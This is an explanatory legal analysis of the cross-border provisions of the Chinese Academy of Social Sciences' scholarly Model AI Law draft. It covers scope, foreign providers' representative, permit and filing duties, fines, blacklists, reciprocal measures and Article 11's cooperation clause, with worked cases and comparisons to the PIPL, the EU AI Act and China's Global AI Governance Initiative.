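# International cooperation and foreign AI providers in the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Model AI Law

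## Which text to read and what legal status it has

The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (Model AI Law, or MAIL) is a proposed AI statute for China. Some translators write "Demonstration" instead of "Model". Legal scholars led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution in Beijing, published the first version in August 2023 and have revised it several times since. The draft covers the whole field of AI, from public computing power to fines. A few articles deal with cross-border matters: AI activity abroad that affects China, the duties of foreign companies, cooperation with other countries, and how China may respond to countries that restrict its AI industry. The Chinese government set out principles for international AI governance in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, but it has not published a draft AI law.

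The Model AI Law is a text written by scholars and has no legal force. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, sorts Chinese legal rules into four tiers: laws at the level of the National People's Congress (the legislature), administrative regulations, departmental and local regulations, and normative documents. The Model AI Law belongs to none of them. Companies cannot be in breach of it, regulators cannot base penalties on it, and it creates no obligations for China toward other states. Its requirements for foreign providers would apply only if the legislature enacted them as written.

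### Who wrote it, and why

Version 1.0 came out of a CASS research project on AI ethics review and regulation. In *Forum*, a set of expert comments on that version, Webster and Zhou name the team's leader as Zhou Hui, then deputy director of the academy's Cyber and Information Law Research Office. The draft appeared within about three months of a mid-2023 announcement by the State Council, China's cabinet, that it would work toward an AI law. The drafters described their text as a reference for legislative work and said from the start that a version 2.0 would follow. Wang Jun, one of the drafters, also gave the commercial reason that clear obligations would improve the business environment.

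### Four versions

Version 1.0 came out on 15 August 2023 according to Wang and colleagues, or on 16 August according to Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First “Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0(Expert Draft)*. Version 1.1 followed on 7 September 2023. It dealt with safety issues and how to divide responsibilities, and its drafters expected to revise it again, according to *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), a notice from the law firm Akin.

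CASS, the Internet Society of China and several universities presented version 2.0 at a conference on 16 April 2024. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) lists new material on open-source communities, training data and the protection of AI output. Wang and colleagues also list an expert committee on AI ethics, duties for state bodies and platform operators, and tax benefits for investment in AI safety.

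Version 3.0 has two dates. Yang, in *让知产力绽放新质生产力*, a report for the newspaper *Legal Daily*, puts the formal release on 29 March 2025, at a forum of the China Law Society's association for network and information law. The multilingual edition followed on 28 June 2025 on Zenodo, a public archive for research. In the Zenodo summary, Zhou, Cao and colleagues, in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, describe a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI, protection for whistleblowers, rights for end users, help for small companies, and a procedure for checking whether existing rules still fit the technology. They call 3.0 the "second iteration", a label that *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) also carries, so only the version number reliably distinguishes the two in a citation.

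Version 3.0 is the current text, and the one to read for what the drafters now propose; no version 4.0 is known as of early December 2026. Much of the English-language commentary is still based on version 1.0, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), organised by the consultancy Concordia AI, prints in full in English and Chinese. The article numbers and wording discussed from here on are from version 1.0, not the current draft. The published summaries of 2.0 and 3.0 mention no change to the cross-border articles, but they are short and focus on what is new, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that those articles are unchanged.

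Version 1.0 also reads like a working draft. Article 63, which sets the fine for acting without a permit, refers to Article 32, on the public's right to ask for clarification, instead of Article 24, which contains the permit requirement. The English translation omits the second paragraph of Article 64, on cancelling the filing of a provider that closes down or commits serious violations, so the Chinese text is the one to use for disputed points.

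### Developers, providers and users

Article 71 defines three roles. A developer (called a "researcher and developer" in the translation) designs algorithms, labels training data, trains and tunes models, or tests and deploys them. A provider supplies AI, or technical support for it, for commercial purposes or to the public, so a free public service counts. A user uses AI in line with its nature and purpose.

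The Chinese text defines developers as those who engage *only* (仅) in research and development, so a company that trains a model and also sells access to it is a provider, not a developer. In the English version, "only" has moved and seems merely to introduce the definition. The Model AI Law defines AI broadly. Its definition covers automated systems that operate with some autonomy and influence a physical or virtual environment through prediction, recommendation or decision-making, along with their data, models, interfaces and the devices that contain them.

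### The Negative List and filing

The law's main regulatory tool is the Negative List, a list of AI products and services that require a permit. Under Article 24, nobody may research, develop or provide a listed product until the authority has granted one. Listed products are lawful with a permit, although the list's name suggests a ban and one contributor to Webster and Zhou's forum described the items as off-limits.

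Under Article 23, the authority would draw up the list on two criteria. The first is the AI's importance to economic and social development. The second is the harm to national security, the public interest, individual rights or economic order that would follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally obtained and used it. This second criterion concerns hostile interference and misuse, and does not easily cover an accident caused by the system's own malfunction. The draft contains no list, and Article 73 only requires the authority to publish one at least six months before the law takes effect. Jason Zhou and Mingli Shi, two of the forum's contributors, saw this as the main gap, since a long or vague list would turn a targeted permit system into a general one. Advice based on the draft is also limited because nobody can yet say whether a particular chatbot or medical system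 would need a permit.

An application would include the applicant's quality management and ethics review systems and a security assessment. The authority would make a preliminary check within 10 working days and decide within 45 days of accepting the application, with a possible 10-day extension. If a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changed the risk, the holder would have to apply again. Reapplying could be the most burdensome part of the system for a product that changes every few weeks, depending on how large a change in risk the authority would tolerate.

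Products not on the list need only filing (registration). Under Article 44, a provider has 10 working days after it begins to offer the product to submit its name and contact details, the type of algorithm, the area of application and a self-assessment of safety/security. The authority then has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display. Wang and colleagues describe a similar registry already run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which held about 2,579 entries by August 2024. Providers of certain recommendation, deep-synthesis and generative systems must register there before they offer the service. The filing rule in version 1.0 would thus cover far more products than the existing registry, but it would let providers launch them before filing.

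The draft proposes a National AI Office, which would issue permits. Shi said the motive was that several agencies claim power over the same subject and get in each other's way, which a Chinese saying describes as nine dragons governing the water. She doubted that a new office alone would fix this, because the personal information law had also named a coordinator and supervision stayed fragmented. The office would need explicit powers of investigation and enforcement, and the existing agencies would have to give up some of theirs.

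### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security. The translators of DigiChina's edition explain in a note that they used "security" where the text seemed to concern cybersecurity, data or social stability, "safety" where it was closer to AI safety as scientists abroad use the term, and "safety/security" where both seemed intended. These are judgments about meaning, and they sometimes give the same Chinese phrase different English translations. For example, 安全评估 is a "security assessment" in Article 26, which lists the papers for a permit, but a "safety/security evaluation" in Article 39, which sets a general duty. An English reader could think these are two different procedures. The meaning is clear in Article 52, where the review concerns national security.

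### The cross-border articles

Seven articles of version 1.0 contain most of the cross-border content. "Outside the PRC" translates 境外, which in Chinese legal usage means outside mainland China and so includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The translators worded it in three slightly different ways, with no difference in meaning.

| Article in version 1.0 | Subject | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Scope | Covers AI activity inside the PRC, and activity outside it that affects or may affect China's national security, public interests, or the rights of its people and organisations |
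| 11 | International cooperation | The state takes part in exchanges and rule-making and promotes mutual recognition of AI rules and standards |
| 25 | Permit conditions | Sets the conditions for a Negative List permit, including incorporation in the PRC |
| 41 | Authorized representative | Developers and providers outside the PRC that Article 2 covers must set up an office or name a representative inside it |
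| 52 | Security review | Activity that affects or may affect national security must pass a review, and the decision is final |
| 59 | Overseas countermeasures | The authority may list foreign persons or organisations whose AI activity harms China or its citizens, and restrict or ban their AI activity in the PRC |
| 60 | Reciprocal measures | China may answer discriminatory AI restrictions by another country or region in kind |

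The table does not give the corresponding article numbers for versions 2.0 and 3.0. The drafters added whole topics in both, so the numbering has very probably shifted, and a citation to the current draft needs the text of 3.0. Version 1.0 also uses the term "Negative List" in two ways. The list in Article 23 contains products and services, but under Article 59 the authority places foreign people and organisations on a Negative List, and the draft does not specify whether this is the same list.

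### Where the official law stands

Two official bodies publish yearly legislative plans, and accounts of China's AI law often confuse the two. The State Council's plans include the bills it intends to send to the legislature, and its 2023 and 2024 plans both listed a draft AI law among them. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress would deliberate on the bill, but Wang and colleagues report that its 2024 plan mentioned only projects "related to the healthy development of artificial intelligence", and only for preparatory work.

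The State Council's plan for 2025 did not name the AI law and referred more vaguely to legislative efforts for the healthy development of AI. According to *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025), this led many to conclude that China had paused the project. Several deputies to the National People's Congress still wanted a comprehensive AI law, according to a front-page *Legal Daily* report of 17 June 2025 cited in Geopolitechs' *China’s AI Law*. In October the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted recommendations for the 2026–30 five-year plan, which call for stronger law-based governance of science and technology (Cao, *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, 2026). Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* reports that AI legislation is in the legislature's work plans for both 2025 and 2026. By June 2026, *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an article in a Hong Kong journal,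 treated it as settled that China would strengthen its research on AI legislation and move on to drafting.

Legal 500 notes that no official draft of an AI law has appeared, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) confirms that China had not enacted a comprehensive law. A company with a real case has to consult the rules in force, including the Cyberspace Administration's provisions on recommendation algorithms (in effect since March 2022) and deep synthesis (since January 2023), its interim measures on generative AI (since August 2023), and the data laws of 2021.

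### Do scholars' drafts shape official ones?

Scholars' drafts sometimes shape Chinese legislation, but the best-documented precedent is discouraging. In the early 2000s, a government office asked a team that included the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua to work on a personal information law. The team finished a draft in 2005, but the effort then stalled for years. Technology and law had changed by the time officials resumed it, and Webster and Zhou recount that little of the 2005 text is visible in the statute that took effect in 2021.

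Wang and colleagues use the same law to support the opposite lesson, that experts have "substantially shaped" Chinese legislation. They cite DigiChina's interview with Zhou Hanhua, which is also the basis of the more sceptical account. The two readings can be partly reconciled, since a scholar may advise on a law for fifteen years without much of his first draft surviving. But the sceptical account is more specific about the text, which is what matters here. The names of Wang and his four co-authors also appear among the thirty drafters of version 3.0, so their article is probably best read as an account from inside the project.

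The Model AI Law starts from a somewhat weaker position than the 2005 draft did, because it grew out of an academic project and, going by its drafters' own description, not a government request. Its sponsors are well connected, so the people who write the official bill have a good chance of reading it, but they may not copy from it. An editor's note to *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a journal symposium in which Zhou Hui took part, credits the academic drafts with making support for legislation the mainstream view among scholars, though the aims, structure and rules of such a law remained in dispute. The permit system is one example. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues), the separate Scholars' Draft of March 2024, has no negative list, so the official drafters cannot follow both groups of scholars on that question.

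## Deciding whether a foreign provider is covered and what it must do

Under version 1.0, a foreign firm must first determine whether the law applies to it, and then whether its product is on the Negative List. If the product is listed, the firm must have a company in China. Both later versions keep the permit and filing system, according to the summaries in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* and by Zhou and colleagues. The additions most likely to change a foreign firm's position are the rules on open-source models and, in 3.0, the safe harbor for generative AI. Both are worth checking in the text of 3.0 before relying on the steps below.

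### Scope: Article 2

Under the second paragraph of Article 2, the law covers a foreign firm if its AI activity affects or may affect China's national security, its public interests, or the rights of its people and organisations.

A firm can meet Article 2's test without a Chinese office, a Chinese customer or a website in Chinese. The article sets no minimum for how many people are affected or how severely. The effect need not be harmful, because the Chinese verb, 影响, is neutral, and it need not have happened yet, because the wording is "may affect". To stay outside the law, a company would have to show that its AI could not affect any Chinese person or organisation, which is hard for anything on the open internet. Version 1.0 has no exemption for research or personal use.

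It is also unclear whether an individual "of the PRC" means a person in China or a Chinese national anywhere. On the wider reading, a German employer that screens job applications with AI comes under the law when a Chinese citizen living in Berlin applies. The practical effect would be small because the employer is only a user, and users have few duties in version 1.0.

### The authorized representative: Article 41

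Developers and providers abroad that fall under the second paragraph of Article 2 must set up a dedicated office in mainland China or name a representative there. They must also give the AI authority the name and contact details of the office or representative. In DigiChina's English text, the reference to Article 2 comes first in the sentence, so a reader could think the duty applies to every AI company in the world. The Chinese text limits the duty to the firms that Article 2 covers, although Article 2 is so broad that the difference is smaller than it should be.

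Article 41 sets no deadline, and it does not specify whether a law firm could act as representative or whether the representative would be liable for the foreign company's breaches. A cautious adviser would settle the question of liability by contract before the representative accepted the role.

Besides naming a representative, covered providers would have to report security incidents, tell people they are dealing with an AI, keep risk records for at least three years and carry out an audit at least every two years. Article 14 requires AI activity to adhere to "socialist core values" and bans content that damages the national image. It has no exception for services that operate abroad.

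### Filing or a permit: Articles 44 and 25

If the product is not on the Negative List, the provider must file within 10 working days of starting to offer it and report any later change to the filed information within 10 working days. Only providers must file, so a lab that only does research does not have to. Article 44 does not mention the Chinese market when it sets the start of the filing period. Read literally, it would make a service that launched in Europe in 2022 and gained its first Chinese user in 2026 years late. A regulator would probably count from the day the law began to apply to the firm, but the draft should state this.

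Listed products need a permit, and the conditions in Article 25 exclude any company that exists only abroad. The applicant must be a legal person established in mainland China, and its main person in charge must be a Chinese citizen. It must also have specialist staff and suitable premises, facilities and funds. Appointing a representative under Article 41 does not satisfy any of these conditions. A foreign company would have to form a Chinese subsidiary and appoint a Chinese citizen to run it. Article 25 does not limit foreign ownership, so a wholly foreign-owned subsidiary could qualify unless another law prevented it.

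The permit rule covers research and development as well as sales. Together with Article 2, it would require a laboratory in California to hold a Chinese permit before developing a listed type of AI that might affect Chinese interests, even if the laboratory never meant to release the AI in China. The drafters may not have intended this, but nothing in Articles 2, 24 or 25 rules it out.

### Security review: Article 52

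Developers and providers whose activity affects or may affect national security must pass a security review under "relevant national regulations". Article 2 uses the same wording on national security to set out which foreign developers and providers the law covers, so those covered on that ground would also need a review. A firm covered only because it affects consumers' rights would not.

The review decision is final, which under Chinese administrative law normally means the company cannot challenge it in court. Article 52 does not specify what the reviewers examine or how long they may take, and Article 53 only requires the authority to set a time limit and keep to it. This is probably the least predictable step for a foreign investor, because an investor could meet every condition for a permit and still fail the review.

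### Fines and the list of foreign offenders: Articles 61, 63 and 59

Article 61 is the general penalty clause. The authority first orders the company to correct the breach, issues a warning, confiscates illegal gains and orders it to suspend or end the service. A company that refuses to correct the breach faces a fine of up to RMB 1 million. In serious cases the ceiling rises to RMB 50 million or 4% of the previous year's revenue, and the managers responsible can be fined up to RMB 1 million each.

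Article 61 caps fines in serious cases at RMB 50 million or 4% of revenue, but does not specify which limit governs. The two are equal when revenue is RMB 1.25 billion. The percentage gives a higher limit of RMB 80 million at revenue of RMB 2 billion, and a lower one of RMB 20 million at RMB 500 million. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 has the same formula with 5%, and practice under the data laws suggests that regulators would use the higher figure. In July 2022, for example, the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi about RMB 8 billion.

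Article 61 also does not specify whether revenue means worldwide or Chinese revenue. For a company that earns RMB 2 billion worldwide, including RMB 100 million in China, the percentage ceiling would be RMB 80 million if worldwide revenue counts and RMB 4 million if only Chinese revenue counts.

Under Article 63, anyone who works on a listed product without a permit, or beyond the permit's terms, can be fined up to 4% of revenue, with no fixed sum as an alternative maximum. A company with revenue of RMB 100 million could therefore pay at most RMB 4 million for working without a permit, but up to RMB 50 million for a serious failure to file. A laboratory with no revenue could not be fined under Article 63.

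Several cross-references in these clauses are wrong:

- Because Article 63 cites Article 32 instead of Article 24, a company could argue that the fine has no legal basis, though Article 63 describes the offence clearly enough for a court to treat the number as a slip.
- Article 61 punishes breaches of Articles 34 to 51, but the chapter on developers' and providers' duties runs from 33 to 50. Taken literally, the clause omits the duty to test a product before launch and includes a list of the authority's own tasks.
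- The second paragraph of Article 64, which is missing from the English, cites Article 42 for the duty to cancel a filing. That duty is in Article 49.

The pattern suggests that the drafters added or moved articles late and did not update the references.

Article 59 deals only with people and organisations abroad. If their AI activity infringes Chinese citizens' rights or harms national security or the public interest, the authority may put them on a Negative List, announce the listing, and restrict or ban their AI activity in mainland China. Article 59 is narrower than Article 2 because it requires an actual infringement or danger. It also protects the rights of citizens but not those of organisations, so a foreign firm that damaged only a Chinese company's interests would be subject to the law but would not face this sanction unless the public interest was also involved.

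The list in Article 59 is clearly a blacklist of people and organisations, although it shares its name with the list of products that need a permit. Article 59 provides no hearing for those on the blacklist and no procedure for getting off it.

### First case: selling model access to a Chinese customer

A Singapore company trains a language model, runs it on servers in Singapore and sells access to an insurer in Shanghai, whose staff use it to summarise claims.

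The company is a provider because it supplies AI for commercial purposes. One business customer is enough, even if the public never sees the service. Article 2 applies because the summaries influence how the insurer handles its policyholders' claims, and so the service affects the rights of people and an organisation in China. The company must name a representative in mainland China. If the model is not on the Negative List, the company must also file within 10 working days of starting the service and take on the general duties of a provider.

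If the model is listed, the Singapore company cannot obtain the permit itself and needs a Chinese subsidiary with a Chinese citizen in charge. A permit for the insurer would not solve the problem, because the Singapore company would still be providing a listed product without one. A security review would follow if the claims data or the model's role raised a national security concern.

If the company had annual revenue of RMB 2 billion and ignored these requirements, the authority would first order it to comply and could fine it RMB 1 million if it refused. If the authority considered the case serious, the fine could reach RMB 80 million if the law is read as counting worldwide revenue.

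By contrast, China's binding rules on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, as *A Short Survey of Viewing Large Language Models in Legal Aspect* (2023) explains. The insurer's internal tool would fall outside them, although the data laws would still matter. Version 1.0 would therefore cover many business-to-business suppliers that the current generative AI rules do not.

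### Second case: a model published abroad for free download

A university laboratory in Canada publishes a model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, on a public website. The laboratory charges nothing and has no dealings with China.

The laboratory is still a provider, because supplying a model to the public counts even when it is free, and Article 71 does not restrict "the public" to people in China. Somebody in China may download the weights and use them in a way that affects others, so the laboratory meets the "may affect" test on the day it publishes them. It must then name a representative in China and file within 10 working days.

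Some of the remaining duties make little sense for a downloadable model. Article 47 requires a provider to keep the logs that its product generates automatically, but these are on the computers of whoever runs the model. Article 34 can require a provider to suspend or withdraw its product after a serious problem is discovered, but nobody can recall copies that others have already downloaded.

If the model were of a listed type, the laboratory would need a permit and would have to form a Chinese company to apply for one. In practice it would ignore the law. The burden of complying would fall on Chinese businesses that built products on the model, since they are providers inside China and have their own filing or permit duties.

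Qiheng Chen, a contributor to Webster and Zhou's forum, objected that version 1.0 did not treat open-source models separately, although their developers may be researchers who cannot afford ongoing compliance. The later versions address open source, and Zhou and colleagues mention incentives for it in version 3.0. The result for open-source models is the one most likely to differ under the current draft. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) found a similar gap in the binding rules, where the legal position of models trained abroad, such as Meta's LLaMA, was still unclear.

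### What China could enforce

China can pass a law about conduct in Canada, but its officials cannot normally inspect a Canadian laboratory or collect a fine there without Canada's consent. They can act against a foreign provider's subsidiary, bank account or customers in China, or against the connection between its servers and users there. Article 59 accordingly lets the authority restrict only activities that take place inside mainland China.

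The sanctions therefore most affect firms that have, or want, Chinese business. The Singapore company could lose its customer and its access to the market, while the Canadian laboratory would lose little beyond Chinese downloads. Regulators already have a similar power under Article 20 of the generative AI measures, which allows the Cyberspace Administration to have technical steps taken against services from abroad that break Chinese law. Few companies had reason to worry about it at first. *Missing Value Chain* reported in January 2024 that no foreign company was active in China's generative AI market.

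### Comparison with the Personal Information Protection Law and the EU AI Act

The Model AI Law takes much of its cross-border text from the Personal Information Protection Law. Article 41 repeats that law's Article 53 on representatives almost word for word, with AI in place of personal information. Article 59 does the same with Article 42, under which the Cyberspace Administration may put foreign offenders on a list and stop others from sending them personal information. The older law has its own name for that list, but Article 59 in version 1.0 uses "Negative List" instead, which probably explains the confusion of terms.

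The Model AI Law's scope differs from that of China's older Personal Information Protection Law. Article 3 of the older law covers handling data abroad about people in China if the purpose is to offer them products or services, if the handler analyses their behaviour, or in other cases set by law. A company can usually tell whether it is doing one of these things.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act also requires a link to EU territory. Its Article 2 covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, as well as foreign providers and users of systems whose output is used in the EU. The Act requires representatives only for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and its Article 54 exempts open-source models unless they present systemic risks. The Canadian laboratory would probably not need a representative in the EU.

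| | Model AI Law 1.0 | Personal Information Protection Law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link needed for activity abroad | Affects or may affect Chinese interests | Serves people in China, analyses their behaviour, or another case set by law | Supplies the EU market, or output is used in the EU |
| Who needs a representative | All covered foreign developers and providers | All covered foreign handlers of personal data | Foreign providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models, with an open-source exemption for the models |
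| Blacklist of foreign persons | Yes; limits their AI activity in China | Yes; limits the personal data they may receive | No; regulators act against the product |
| Ceiling on fines | RMB 50 million or 4% of revenue | RMB 50 million or 5% of revenue | Varies; for general-purpose models, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### The argument over jurisdiction

None of the five contributors to Webster and Zhou's forum discussed how far Article 2 reaches. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, came closest, saying he expected overlapping filings and security assessments to make global compliance programmes harder to run. Chinese scholars have addressed the question more directly. In *人工智能立法*, a comparison of Chinese and EU legislation, Xu and Zhang (2024) make the best-developed case for a broad scope.

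Xu and Zhang argue that China's rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI apply only within China, partly because they rank too low in the legal hierarchy to apply abroad. A multinational could therefore avoid Chinese law by storing Chinese citizens' data abroad or running its algorithms on foreign servers. Xu and Zhang also fear that a purely domestic statute would leave China with little influence over international rules. They propose that Chinese law govern AI activity abroad that affects or may affect national interests, public interests or individual rights, which is nearly the same rule as Article 2.

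Shen and a co-author (2025) make the related argument in *人工智能国际法与国内法的双向互动* that China can shape international AI law through the effects of its domestic law abroad, since national rules can respond quickly. But other countries can copy a good statute whether or not it applies to their companies, so this argument supports having a Chinese AI law more than it supports a broad Article 2.

The gap that Xu and Zhang describe is real but smaller than they suggest. The generative AI measures already apply to foreign services offered to the public in China, and Article 20 provides a way to act against them. Since January 2026, the amended Cybersecurity Law has also covered any foreign person or organisation that endangers mainland China's network security, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026). The remaining gap is other kinds of harm caused by people who don't serve the Chinese market,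 such as a group abroad that uses cloned voices to defraud Chinese pensioners. A test based only on market access would miss them, which is the best reason for a scope clause based on effects.

Part of the case against the "may affect" test comes from the same article. Xu and Zhang criticise the EU for regulating anything that touches its market, which they consider protectionist, likely to cause conflicts between legal systems and harmful to multilateral cooperation. Their own test requires less of a connection than the EU's, so the criticism applies to it at least as strongly. They propose to define when extraterritorial rules become abusive and to block other countries' abusive claims, but do not explain why "may affect" would not itself count as abusive. They also write that China's internal market is not yet large enough, compared with the EU's, to support strict regulation. If so, foreign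 firms would find it easier to stay away than to comply.

Another objection is that this is unfair to companies. When nearly every AI developer in the world is in breach for not having a representative, the authority has to choose which ones to pursue, and a foreign firm cannot tell in advance whether it will be chosen.

The Personal Information Protection Law, which was already available when version 1.0 was drafted, offers a way to meet most of these concerns. It imposes continuing duties on foreign companies that deal with people in China, and it reserves its blacklist for foreigners who do actual harm, whether or not they serve the Chinese market. An AI law built the same way would require the Singapore company to name a representative, leave the Canadian laboratory alone, and still let the authority act against the voice-cloning group.

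## Judging what the cooperation clause commits China to

Version 1.0 sets out foreign companies' obligations to China in detail. China's commitments to other countries are all in Article 11, which is one sentence in Chinese and four in English. If the legislature enacted the article unchanged, it would commit China to a general policy direction but not to any specific action.

### The four undertakings in Article 11

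Article 11 contains four undertakings: exchange and cooperation, participation in international rule-making, mutual recognition of rules and standards, and a widely accepted governance framework. "The State" is the subject of all four, and none has a deadline. Chinese statutes usually mark a duty with the word 应当 ("shall"). Version 1.0 uses it throughout for companies and in several articles for the regulator, but Article 11 omits it and describes what the State does.

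No agency is responsible for carrying out Article 11. Article 51 lists the AI regulator's responsibilities, from public education to investigating offences, and none is international, although the last item leaves room for tasks set by other laws. Under Article 70, a superior body can correct a state body that fails to perform its duties and can punish the officials responsible. That only works if a particular body has the duty, and Article 11 does not name one. A foreign government or company could not sue either, because the public interest lawsuits in Article 67 concern only AI provided in breach of the law.

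The undertakings also require little of China. A single annual conference would satisfy the promise of exchange and cooperation. The promise on rule-making is the most demanding because it includes the "implementation" of international rules and standards, but Article 11 does not specify which ones.

Mutual recognition matters most to companies, but China cannot deliver it alone because the other side has to agree. Under the clause, the State only "promotes" mutual recognition of rules and standards, and certificates and test results are not mentioned. China would be one of the parties, since the Chinese text uses 与 ("with"). DigiChina's English translation has "between other countries, regions, and international organizations", which wrongly suggests that China would arrange recognition among others.

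Article 11 promises a widely accepted framework but does not specify a forum or how many countries must accept it. China could therefore back one organisation's framework and reject another's without breaching the article.

The government does not need Article 11 to cooperate. China had no AI law in force in July 2026, when the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and other departments issued a plan for AI cooperation that includes rules and standards, as Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) reports. Article 11 would at most give officials a statute to cite. Cheng Ying, who helped write the Scholars' Draft, argues for something of this kind in the symposium by Yang and colleagues, where she says an AI law should give legal support to China's part in international governance.

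### Safety duties that version 1.0 lacks

Version 1.0 does not require China to share incident reports with other governments, test models jointly with them or consult them about safety. Under Article 34, a provider reports a security incident to the Chinese authority and normally to its users. If the Singapore company's model failed at the Shanghai insurer, the authority would learn how the incident happened, how far it spread and what the company had done about it. The authority would not have to tell Singapore, but nothing would forbid it, so China could still agree to share such reports by treaty or informally.

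The closest provision to a cross-border warning is a duty between companies. Under the same article, a developer that traces a problem to the research and development stage must immediately notify the other providers. The text does not limit this duty to providers in China, so a Chinese developer would have to warn a foreign company that had built a product on its model.

Published accounts of the later versions mention no new duty toward other governments. In the symposium, Zhou Hui, who led the drafting, says that under version 2.0 the regulator reports on AI development and governance, makes rules, and organises standards, tests and audits. None of the six innovations he lists concerns international cooperation. The summary of version 3.0 by Zhou and colleagues does not mention such a duty either, but only the full text can show whether version 3.0 contains one.

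### A provider with a foreign safety certificate

A German company sells a customer-service chatbot to a bank in Shenzhen. A testing body in Germany has certified the chatbot against an international safety standard, and the company wants the Chinese regulator to accept the certificate instead of requiring a new assessment.

Article 11 does not give the company a right to have its German test certificate accepted in China. If the chatbot is not on the Negative List, the company writes the self-assessment for its filing, so it can attach the certificate and rely on the test results. Article 39 separately requires an evaluation under national regulations, and those regulations would determine whether a German test counts. If the chatbot is listed, the company's Chinese subsidiary needs a security assessment report for its permit application. Article 26 does not specify who may write the report,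 and the regulator could reject a German report.

According to Zhou Hui, Version 2.0 requires filing only from providers whose products reach a certain number of users, so a chatbot with few users would not need to file, with or without a certificate.

The certificate could help if the regulator later decided to fine the company. Under Article 62, one factor the regulator should consider when setting a fine is whether the company followed relevant standards or obtained relevant certifications. The article does not specify whether foreign certificates qualify. The company could argue that they do, but the regulator could give a German certificate less weight than a Chinese one.

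If the company had skipped the audit required every two years and the regulator considered the case serious, the regulator would weigh the certificate along with the company's intent, the damage and any earlier violations. The certificate would not remedy the breach or reduce the fine by a set amount.

A certificate against a Chinese standard would probably carry more weight. Wang and colleagues explain that following even a recommended, non-binding standard can bring a presumption of compliance or serve as favourable evidence in court. The German company should therefore find out whether China has adopted the international standard as a national one. For the company to be entitled to use its certificate in place of a Chinese assessment, China would need an agreement with the EU and a domestic rule on which testing bodies qualify.

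### Reciprocal measures under Article 60

Article 60 allows China to take reciprocal measures "based on the actual situation" against "any country or region" that adopts discriminatory prohibitions, restrictions or similar measures against China in areas such as research, development, investment and trade.

The draft does not define "discriminatory". A law that treats all suppliers alike, such as the EU AI Act, would be hard to describe that way. American controls on the export of advanced chips to China are the obvious candidate for the label. The United States justifies them on national security grounds, but under Article 60 China would decide for itself whether they are discriminatory.

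China would have wide discretion over how it responds to another country's measure. Article 60 does not require consultation first, set an end date, or name the body that decides, whereas Article 59, on the blacklist, names the AI authority. The only limit is the word "reciprocal" (对等), which implies that the response should correspond to the original measure. Even this limit is loose, because China could hardly answer a ban on advanced chips with the same ban. It would have to pick another target, such as that country's AI services or investments.

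Two earlier Chinese laws already grant similar powers. Article 26 of the 2021 Data Security Law has almost the same sentence about data and the technology for using it, and Article 43 of the Personal Information Protection Law has another about personal information. The government could probably already use the Data Security Law to retaliate over AI.

The draft sets no priority between Article 60 and Article 11, so China could retaliate without first trying negotiation and could keep cooperating elsewhere. But retaliation could include withdrawing recognition. If China had accepted the German company's certificate, the company could lose that benefit because of an EU restriction it had nothing to do with. The company could not prevent this through its own conduct, as it could with the blacklist, because the measure would be aimed at its country.

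### Comparison with the Global AI Governance Initiative

The Chinese government announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023. The official English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is dated 20 October. The Initiative is a statement of principles, phrased as suggestions to all countries, and has no legal force. China was still using it two years later, when it submitted the same text to a UN panel on science and technology (*Contribution by China*, 2025, from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body).

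| Subject | Global AI Governance Initiative | Model AI Law 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus-based standards | Countries should develop frameworks, norms and standards based on broad consensus | Nearly the same wording in Article 11 |
| UN institution | Supports discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI | No mention of the UN |
| Developing countries | Should have more say in AI governance and receive cooperation and assistance | No provision |
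| Law of the country served | Suppliers should respect its sovereignty and strictly obey its laws | No duty on Chinese exporters to obey foreign law |
| Exclusive groups and unilateral coercion | Opposes both | No statement; Article 60 permits retaliation |

The wording on standards matches more closely in Chinese than in English. The translators of Article 11 wrote "widely accepted" and the ministry wrote "based on broad consensus", but the Chinese phrase is the same in both documents (具有广泛共识). In the Chinese text of the Initiative, the sentence begins "we reiterate" (我们重申), while the English version has "we call on all countries". The wording was therefore probably in official use before October 2023, and both documents may have taken it from that earlier use.

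The Chinese version of the Initiative goes further than the English by adding that suppliers should accept the legal jurisdiction of the country they serve (接受他国法律管辖). A Chinese company selling a chatbot in Brazil would have to accept the authority of Brazilian regulators, a duty that version 1.0 does not contain. The principle also supports China's own claim over the Singapore company, which sells to a Chinese customer, but gives little support to Article 2's wider claim over the Canadian laboratory.

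The English version of the Initiative also omits the word "maliciously" (恶意). The Chinese version opposes *maliciously* obstructing other countries' AI development and *maliciously* cutting the global supply chain, so China can condemn foreign export controls and still defend its own retaliation as a response without malice. The English version opposes unilateral coercive measures that create barriers, so a measure under Article 60 looks much more like what the Initiative condemns.

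### Did the Initiative influence later versions?

Versions 1.0 and 1.1 came out before the Initiative, so neither can have implemented it. The Initiative and version 1.0 both call for human control of AI, ethics review, non-discrimination and regulation by category, but these similarities are not evidence that the Initiative influenced version 1.0.

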